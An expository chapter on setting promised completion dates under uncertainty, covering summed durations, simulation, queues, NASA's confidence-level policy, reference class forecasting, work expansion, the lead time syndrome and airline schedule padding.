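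Meeting every milestone is harder than meeting a single final date. If the firm allows each of four independent stages its own P90, all four stay within their allowances only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For a 90% chance that all four do, each stage needs its P97.4, or 8.9 days, which adds up to 35.5 days. The firm can promise earlier dates by setting each milestone at the P90 of the total time up to that point, which puts them at days 7.6, 13.6, 19.4 and 25.1. It then meets all four nearly 80% of the time, because time saved early helps with every later date.

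Managers can expect some stages to run late even when the final promise is sound. Splitting the 25.1 days equally gives each stage 6.3 days, the 74th percentile of its predicted duration. All four stages then stay within their allowance in only 30% of jobs, although 90% of jobs finish on time. A manager who adds padding after every late stage will soon be promising 30 days again.

### Forecasting the whole or simulating the parts

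The simplest remedy is to forecast the whole duration directly, as Wayfair did when it stopped adding up separate delivery steps. Past totals already include the effects of correlation and of waiting between stages, so the firm does not have to estimate either. But this method needs records of enough similar jobs, and a firm that has never combined these stages has no such records.

Such a firm can simulate the stages instead. *Programmatic Risk Analysis and the JCL* (Prince, 2018) describes a procedure for costs that works equally well for durations. The analyst gives each part a probability distribution, specifies the correlations between parts, and draws a value for every part many thousands of times. Each set of draws gives one possible total. From these totals, the analyst finds how likely the original point estimate is to be enough, and recommends adding a single reserve to reach an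 acceptable level of confidence.

Leaving out the correlations understates the spread more as the plan is divided into more parts. If each part has a standard deviation equal to 40% of its mean, the total of four equal, independent parts has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. With 100 parts the figure falls to 4%, even though nothing more is known about the work. A correlation of 0.2 between the parts raises it to 18%. As a check, Prince gives typical spreads of 25% to 35% for aircraft and hardware of similar complexity, and 10% to 20% for large electronic systems. A simulation that gives 4% for an aircraft programme has almost certainly left something out.

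Simulation can also handle stages that run side by side, whereas adding up the durations along one path ignores delays on the others. If fitting cannot start until both the cabinets and the plumbing are finished, and each independently has a 90% chance of being ready by Friday, the chance that both are ready by then is only 81%.

### Jobs waiting for the same machine

A job that queues for a machine finishes only after every job ahead of it, so its completion time is also a sum of job times. If each job takes 5 days on average with a standard deviation of 2, the P90 for the job in position *k* is 5*k* + 2.56 × √*k* days. The promised time for the sixteenth customer should be 90 days, whereas adding up sixteen P90s would give 121.

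*Setting due dates in a stochastic single machine environment* (2006) studied this problem with penalties for finishing early and late. It compared two quick procedures that add safety time when setting the dates. Only one of them approaches the lowest possible penalty as the number of jobs grows.

The order of the jobs also affects the promises. With normal durations, the average cost of the best promise is proportional to the standard deviation of the completion time. If a late day costs 4 and an early day costs 1, the best promise is the P80, and its average cost is 1.4 times that standard deviation. Take two jobs that each average 5 days, one with a standard deviation of 1 day and the other of 4. If the more predictable job goes first, the P80 promises are 5.8 and 13.5 days, and the total cost is 7.2. If it goes second, the promises are 8.4 and 13.5 days, and the total cost is 11.4. The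 second customer waits as long either way, but the first gets an earlier date when the predictable job goes first.

One long job also delays every job behind it, so breaches in a queue come in clusters. *Single-Machine Scheduling with Interval Predictions and Costly Preemption* (Bridges, 2026) proposes a way to limit these delays. The machine takes jobs in order of the upper end of their prediction intervals, lowest first. If a job is still unfinished at its upper end, the machine starts giving the remaining jobs turns of limited length, which grow longer each round.

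Bridges aims to keep the sum of all completion times low. If every job stays within its interval, and no upper end is more than twice the lower end, that sum is at most twice the best possible. After one overrun, taking turns between jobs has the better guarantee only if interrupting a job takes little enough time. In an example with ten jobs whose durations can differ by a factor of 50, an interruption must take less than about 1.24 times the shortest possible duration. These are worst-case bounds, so they do not show how much time a workshop would usually save. A workshop that cannot interrupt jobs can still revise the dates of everyone in the queue when a job overruns.

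### NASA's 70% rule

NASA has used simulation to set its commitments since 2009, when it formally adopted a joint cost and schedule confidence level (JCL), according to its inspector general (NASA OIG). The JCL is the probability that a project will meet both its budget and its date. NASA's *JCL Overview Brochure* and *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy* (Prince, 2019) describe how analysts calculate it.

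1. Build a network of the project's activities, showing which must finish before others can start.
2. Add the costs. Some are fixed, and others, such as salaries, grow with each day an activity lasts.
3. Give the durations and costs a range of uncertainty, usually a triangular distribution, and add specific risks with their probabilities.
4. Simulate the project many times, and count the share of runs that finish within both the budget and the date.

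NASA's policy is to budget for a 70% chance of meeting both the budget and the date, and its policy directive *NID 7120.122* requires a written justification for anything lower. Many combinations of budget and date reach 70%, because a later date can make up for a smaller budget. If cost and duration were independent, choosing the 70% quantile of each would give a joint level of only 49%, and reaching 70% would take about the 84% quantile of each. In practice they are correlated, because running late adds staff costs, so the quantiles needed are somewhat lower.

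NASA then divides the commitment between two levels of management. The US Government Accountability Office's annual audit, *NASA* (2026), explains that the project manager receives a budget and schedule with some reserves. The agency's commitment to Congress includes further reserves, which headquarters can hold back and release if the project needs them.

NASA seems to keep fewer than 70% of these commitments. GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined 53 major projects that had finished development since 2009 or were close to finishing. Only 30 of them, or 57%, had kept their development costs from growing by 15% or more. The share that stayed within their original budgets can't be higher than that, and the share that also met their dates may be lower. The count is an imperfect test of the rule because it must include some projects that NASA approved before 2009.

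Prince's 2019 presentation compares original baselines with actual costs for 13 missions that had complete data and did have a joint confidence level. Six of them finished at or below their baseline. If each had a 70% chance, six or fewer would succeed only about 6% of the time, and the chance of meeting the budget alone should have been above 70%. The sample is small, but the result is in the same direction as GAO's count.

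Prince also compared the same 13 missions with 25 that had no joint confidence level. Development costs grew by an average of 28.0% with the policy and 27.5% without it, measured from each project's own estimate at its preliminary design review. Schedules grew by 29.1% with the policy and 27.7% without it. The policy therefore does not seem to have made project teams' estimates more realistic. This comparison does not test the reserves, because it measures growth from the team's estimate and the agency's commitment includes money above that estimate.

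The 2026 audit gives a more favourable picture of a single year, in which 4 of 18 projects in development reported a new delay or cost overrun. At that annual rate, a three-year project would have only a 47% chance of avoiding any delay or overrun. Of the four projects that finished development during the audit, only the IMAP space probe met its original date, launching three months early and under budget. An experimental supersonic aircraft flew more than three and a half years late, a radar satellite launched more than two and a half years late, and the Orion crew capsule was three years behind schedule.

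A 70% level also does not limit the size of the failures. In GAO's interview *Our 2025 Assessment of NASA's Major Projects* (2025), auditor Bill Russell says five projects in the Artemis Moon programme overran by almost $7 billion in total. The other 48 projects in the count overran by $8.1 billion.

Headquarters reserves are a buffer shared across projects, and they save money only if successful projects return what they do not need. Bitten (2017) notes that the benefit of pooling shrinks when projects keep their unused budget and time. IMAP kept its unused reserves in 2025, moving $22.2 million from development into its own operations. A little over half covered cost increases it had already identified, but none of the money went to projects that were over budget. The National Academies' *Powering Science* (2017) describes a group of missions that shared reserves more effectively. Managers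 budgeted at the 70th percentile, held the reserves above the individual missions and moved money to those with larger overruns, which improved cost performance across the group.

### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting instead forecasts the project as a whole. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps: choosing a group of similar finished projects, finding the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project within it. Planners calculate how far each past project exceeded its estimate and add the chosen quantile of those overruns, called an uplift, to the new estimate.

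This applies the conformal correction with ratios to whole projects, so it relies on the new project being exchangeable with the old ones. With 19 comparable projects, the 10th smallest ratio of actual to estimated duration gives P50 and the 16th gives P80.

The British government made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003. Park collected 39 British transport projects with budgets at P50 and 68 American ones with budgets set at P70 by simulation. Concept's *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025) gives comparable figures for Norway, which sets a target cost at P50 and a budget at about P85.

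| Commitment | Projects | Intended to stay within it | Stayed within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British budgets, P50 | 39 | 50% | 62% |
| American budgets, P70 | 68 | 70% | 53% |
| Norwegian target costs, P50 | 94 | 50% | 41% |
| Norwegian budgets, about P85 | 94 | 85% | 74% |

The British P50 may be accurate, because with only 39 projects, chance could explain the extra 12 points. Chance cannot plausibly explain the American shortfall, or the Norwegian one at P85. Park credits the British result to reference class forecasting, but the two countries may differ in other ways, and a result at P50 is weak evidence about whether the method's upper quantiles are right. The British distribution also had a long tail, with the median project 4.8% under budget and the worst 176% over.

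Park also reports that average overruns in Britain fell from 38% to 5% after the change. The 38% comes from an earlier review of 50 public projects, while the 5% covers only completed transport projects. Some of the fall could therefore come from which projects were counted, though a drop that large probably reflects better budgets too.

Few studies compare the two remedies directly. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) found that reference class forecasting did better than simulation for both cost and time. However, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) note in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 studies, that the test used a single construction project and that reference class forecasting did better only when the past projects were similar enough. They also cite a Saudi study in which a model based on specific risks did better than reference classes.

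Choosing the class involves the same trade-off as calibrating groups of jobs separately. A class of all road projects is large but varied, so its P80 uplift is high. A class of long bridges in one country is more relevant, but may contain too few projects to estimate P80. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several ways to give the most similar projects more weight, but researchers haven't tested any of these methods widely.

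Some governments avoid the choice by adding a fixed percentage. Svejvig (2025) reports that Denmark's transport ministry adds 50% at the first review of a project and 30% at the second, or 15% for roads. But a single percentage gives different breach rates for different work. If the estimate is the median and outcomes are lognormal, a 30% margin gives a breach rate of 9% when the log standard deviation is 0.2 and 30% when it is 0.5.

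All the percentages in the table are about cost, and a project can stay within budget and still be late. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) examined 111 Norwegian projects and found that three in four cost less than their budget. They finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both their cost and their time targets.

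## When the promised date changes how long the work takes

The critical ratio gives the best promise only if the organisation can change the promised time without changing when the job finishes. A print shop that promises Friday instead of Wednesday may just start two days later. Its customers then wait longer for an order that is as likely to be late as before.

### Work that starts later

Suppose a crew starts each ten-day job when 12 days remain before the promised time. A job is late if the work takes more than 12 days, which happens 36% of the time. If the firm moves its promise from 19 days to 25, the crew starts on day 13 instead of day 7, and 36% of jobs are still late. A later promise reduces the number of late jobs only if it leaves more time between the start and the promised time.

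Delaying the start of work can still be sensible. *Order Now, Pickup in 30 Minutes* studies restaurants that quote every online customer the same time until pickup and want to keep down the cost of early and late orders. Under its policy, a free kitchen starts the next order once the time left before pickup falls below a fixed threshold. With the best threshold, the cost is close to the lowest possible both when the restaurant is very busy and when it is very quiet.

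For a single order with no queue, the critical ratio gives the best threshold. If the kitchen starts with *s* minutes left, the order is late when preparation takes longer than *s*. If a minute late is four times as bad as a minute early, the kitchen should start when the time left equals the P80 of preparation time. With a queue, the kitchen has reason to start sooner, because a late start also leaves less time for the next order.

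### Work that fills the time available

Work can also expand after it has started. In 1955, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson proposed, as satire, that work expands to fill the time available. Time magazine describes a test by the psychologist Elliot Aronson, who gave some students five minutes to prepare a talk on smoking and others 15. Both groups then did a similar task with no time limit. The first group took about five minutes and the second took eight on average, so the longer limit still affected the students on the second task.

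*Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (Brannon, Hershberger and Brock, 1999) found the effect without setting a time limit. Students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Before the third set, the researchers told some of them that there would be no fourth, and those students spent longer on the third. Two exact repetitions gave the same result, as did a task with an objective standard.

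A jigsaw experiment found much less expansion. In *More time, more work*, Goswami and Urminsky (2020) gave 116 people the same computer puzzle with a five-minute limit, a 15-minute limit or no limit. They took 2.24, 2.75 and 2.23 minutes on average, differences that could be due to chance. Everyone earned $3 however long they took and could leave after finishing. Extra time also couldn't improve the result, because the puzzle had only one solution, whereas a talk can nearly always be better. Reports and designs are therefore probably more likely than deliveries to take longer when more time is allowed.

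Goswami and Urminsky paid other people to predict the puzzle times accurately, but they greatly overestimated how much the longer limit would lengthen those times. They guessed 3.49 minutes under the short limit and 6.89 under the long one. In further experiments, people gave higher estimates for longer limits even when they knew that the limit was arbitrary and that the worker had not heard of it. An organisation that relies on human estimates should collect them before it mentions a promised date.

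How much expansion matters depends on the share of each added day that the work absorbs. Suppose a job takes *k* extra days for every day the firm adds to the promise, and each extra day of work costs *w*. The best promise then satisfies

*F* = (*L* − *w* × *k*/(1 − *k*)) / (*L* + *E*),

where *F* is the probability that the job, including any expansion, finishes by its promised time. The table applies this to the ten-day job with *L* = 4, *E* = 1 and *w* = 1, assuming that the usual durations apply when the firm promises ten days.

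| Days absorbed per added day (*k*) | Promise with 20% late | Cheapest promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2 days | 15.2 days, 20% late |
| 0.05 | 15.5 days | 15.2 days, 21% late |
| 0.3 | 17.5 days | 14.7 days, 29% late |
| 0.5 | 20.5 days | 12.7 days, 40% late |

In the puzzle experiment, ten more minutes of limit added half a minute of work, so *k* was about 0.05, which would hardly change the promise. Aronson's students used about 0.3 of the extra time. Tasks that last a few minutes are a poor guide to jobs that last weeks, so a firm needs its own estimate of *k*. If the true *k* is 0.5, a firm that insists on a 20% breach rate will promise almost eight days more than it should.

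### Work that starts too early

Factories can have the opposite problem. Many use planning software that schedules each job's release to the shop floor by counting back from its due date. The time it counts back is the planned lead time. If planners lengthen it, jobs start earlier, and the factory can fill up with unfinished work.

Little's law shows how. Over a long period,

average jobs in progress = jobs finished per week × average weeks in progress.

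Suppose a factory is working at its full capacity of 10 jobs a week and has 40 in progress, so a job takes four weeks on average. The planned lead time is four weeks, and many jobs are late because four weeks is only the average. When the planners raise the planned lead time to six weeks, the factory immediately releases the 20 jobs it would have released over the next two weeks, which puts 60 in progress. It still finishes 10 a week, so a job now takes six weeks on average. Each job starts two weeks earlier but queues two weeks longer, and just as many are late. If the planners then raise the planned lead time to eight weeks, 80 jobs will be in progress and a job will take eight weeks on average.

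This loop is called the "lead time syndrome". *Dynamic Planned Lead Times in Production Planning and Control Systems* (Thürer, Fernandes and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Wight in 1970 and the name to Mather and Plossl in 1977. In *The effect of updating lead times on the performance of hierarchical planning*, Selçuk, Fransoo and de Kok (2006) simulated a factory that makes components in one shop and final products in another. Under certain conditions, frequent updates to the planned lead times made actual lead times erratic and very long.

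Yet two older studies that Thürer and colleagues cite found that longer planned lead times consistently led to more on-time orders. Spare capacity can explain the disagreement. If the factory receives 10 jobs a week but can finish 11, it clears the 20 extra jobs in 20 weeks. After that, jobs take about four weeks again but start six weeks before they are due, so fewer are late. As Kanet pointed out in 1986, the loop continues only if planners see the temporary queue and lengthen the planned lead time again.

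The loop also has a limit in factories that make goods to order, because they cannot release a job before a customer orders it. If customers order six weeks ahead, the example factory has only 60 orders to release. A factory that produces for stock can keep releasing work for demand it expects.

Thürer and colleagues tested this argument by simulating a six-stage, make-to-order assembly line whose slowest stage was busy 90% of the time. More orders finished on time with fixed planned lead times than with ones updated from recent results, but the syndrome was not the reason. In quiet periods, the updated lead times became too short, so the factory released too little work. Stations stood idle, and the postponed jobs lengthened the queue in the next busy period. When the researchers set a minimum planned lead time, updating worked better than fixing. For factories like this, they recommend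 a lower limit on planned lead times instead of an upper one.

The customer set the due dates in these simulations. A firm that quotes its own dates must choose both a promised time and a planned lead time. The table shows a factory with spare capacity that currently quotes six weeks and uses a planned lead time of four.

| Change | Job starts | Promised time | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
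| None | Week 2 | Week 6 | 4 weeks |
| Promise two weeks later | Week 4 | Week 8 | 4 weeks |
| Planned lead time two weeks longer | Week 0 | Week 6 | 6 weeks |
| Both | Week 2 | Week 8 | 6 weeks |

If the firm lengthens only the promise, customers wait two weeks longer and the breach rate stays the same. If it lengthens only the planned lead time, it gets more protection but has to work through the extra jobs first, and may start the loop. If it lengthens both, jobs start when they did before, so work in progress does not change and the full two weeks protect the promise.

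### A better record without faster work

When later promises reduce the breach rate, a manager can mistake this for better operations. US airlines provide the best data on this problem because they publish scheduled times months ahead and regulators rank them on punctuality. A flight counts as on time if it arrives within 14 minutes of its scheduled time, according to the trade site AirInsight.

Deshpande and Arıkan (2012), in *The Impact of Airline Flight Schedules on Flight Delays*, estimated how likely each domestic flight by a major US carrier in 2007 was to arrive on time under its schedule. They then used the critical ratio in reverse to calculate which ratio of the costs of arriving late and early would make that probability the best choice. For a large share of flights, the implied cost of arriving late was lower than the cost of arriving early. Flights with more connecting passengers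 were no more likely to be on time, although a delay would disrupt more journeys.

Airlines have scheduled flights more cautiously over time. Zhang, Salant and Van Mieghem (2018), in *Where did the time go?*, followed 43 million flights by five airlines on routes that each airline served every year from 1997 to 2017. In 1997, Delta's flight from Albuquerque to Atlanta took 170 minutes on average, three minutes longer than the 167 scheduled. By 2017 it took 174 minutes on average, but Delta scheduled 183, so the average flight was nine minutes shorter than scheduled.

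Across all these flights, scheduled times rose by 8.1%. Padding accounted for 4.1 percentage points of that, slower movement on the ground for 3.4 and time in the air for 0.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute about nine-tenths of the added padding to airlines aiming for a higher chance of arriving on time, and the rest to flight times becoming less predictable. They infer each airline's target from its schedule, so a change in scheduling habits would also look like a deliberate change of target.

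The average time from landing to gate rose from 5.8 minutes to 7.4. The study attributes the slower ground movement to congestion, but some of it might come from the padding itself, if flights that land early have to wait for a gate. The study does not separate these causes.

Competition seems to hold padding down. When another airline joined a route, the other airlines' targeted chance of being on time was 3.9 percentage points lower two years later, and when one left it was 3.1 points higher. This could be because passengers compare flight times more than punctuality. But airlines do not join or leave routes at random, so something else may have caused the changes.

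Longer schedules need not be the main reason an airline becomes more punctual. Manchiraju, Sohoni and Deshpande (2023), in *It's not simply luck*, compared US airlines from 2005 to 2015 and found that operational improvements were most strongly associated with changes in punctuality. Schedule padding came second, and changes to routes and timetables third. Both padding and operational improvements had less effect on routes with more variable travel times, as we would expect from the quantiles of flight time. If flight times are normally distributed and the scheduled time is the mean, adding five minutes raises the on-time share from 50% to 69% when the standard deviation is 10 minutes, but only to 60% when it is 20.

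*It's Not Simply Luck* (2022), an earlier version of the study, also measured luck, the difference between actual and expected results. Luck was more strongly associated with an airline's ranking than padding or operations were. An airline can also drop in the rankings because a competitor has lengthened its schedule. In University at Buffalo's *How to make flights more punctual*, Sohoni calls padding a possible "necessary evil" for keeping flights on time.

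A firm can estimate how much of the fall in its breach rate came from padding its promises, but the answer depends on which change it counts first. Suppose it lengthens its promise for the ten-day job from 15.2 days to 19.0 and also cuts the median duration to nine days. The breach rate falls from 20% to 6.8%. With the faster work but the old promise, the rate would have been 14.6%, so faster work seems to account for 5.4 points and padding for 7.8. With the longer promise but the old work, it would have been 10%, so by this calculation padding accounts for 10 points and faster work for 3.2. Reporting both results is more honest than choosing one. To check whether the work itself has improved, the firm can measure every year's jobs against the same old promise.

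### What a forecast learns from past promises

Past records show how long jobs took under the promises the firm made at the time. If those promises affected how long the jobs took, a forecast trained on the records can give the wrong quantile for a new promise, even with plenty of data.

A crew that starts each job when 12 days remain before the promised date is a bad case. Its firm promises 19 days, finds that 36% of jobs are late, and recalculates P90 from the total time between order and completion, including the 7 days before work starts.

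| Promise | Crew waits | Late | P90 of recorded total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.0 days | 7.0 days | 36% | 26.0 days |
| 26.0 days | 14.0 days | 36% | 32.9 days |
| 32.9 days | 20.9 days | 36% | 39.9 days |

Each correction adds seven days, and the breach rate never falls. The promises are causing this, although the records look as if conditions keep getting worse for some outside reason. The firm can avoid the problem by recording when work starts and forecasting the time from start to finish, whose P90 stays at 19.0 days.

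Expansion is harder to detect because the forecast can remain calibrated. Suppose a firm promises 19 days for jobs with a median of ten, and every job that could finish early expands to fill the 19 days. 10% of jobs are still late and P90 is still 19.0 days, but the average job now takes 19.5 days instead of 11.3, and the firm can no longer tell from its records that half the jobs could have finished within ten. If new equipment halved the necessary work, nearly every job would still finish on day 19, and the forecast would give the firm no reason to shorten its promise.

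### Separate targets and deliberate variation

A firm can protect the work and the records by giving staff a target that does not depend on the customer's promise. Staff could start the ten-day job as soon as the order arrives and aim for day 10, while the firm promises the customer 19 days. NASA's division of reserves between project managers and headquarters follows the same principle. The internal target will lose its effect if staff treat day 19 as the real deadline. Managers also need to use it carefully in performance reviews, because half of jobs miss a median target even when everyone works well. If they punish those misses, staff will ask for longer targets and the padding will return.

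The firm can test whether promised dates affect how long the work takes by assigning the dates at random. For example, it could promise the P80 date for half of a set of similar jobs and the P90 date for the other half. It should compare completion times rather than breach rates, which would differ even if the dates had no effect on the work. Comparing past jobs with long and short promises would not answer the question, because the firm probably gave longer promises to jobs it expected to take longer.

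For the ten-day job, the two promised dates are 3.8 days apart. If the later date lengthens the work by a quarter of that gap, average completion times differ by 0.9 days, and the firm needs about 650 jobs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it lengthens the work by half the gap, about 160 jobs per group are enough. Dividing the difference in average completion times by 3.8 gives an estimate of *k*.

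Varying the customer's promise could also change who places an order, so a cleaner test gives all customers the same promise and varies only the date staff see. Jobs with earlier dates may still go ahead of the others on shared machines, which would exaggerate the dates' effect. Assigning the dates to separate crews, each with its own equipment, prevents this, but the firm then needs enough crews to average out the differences between them.
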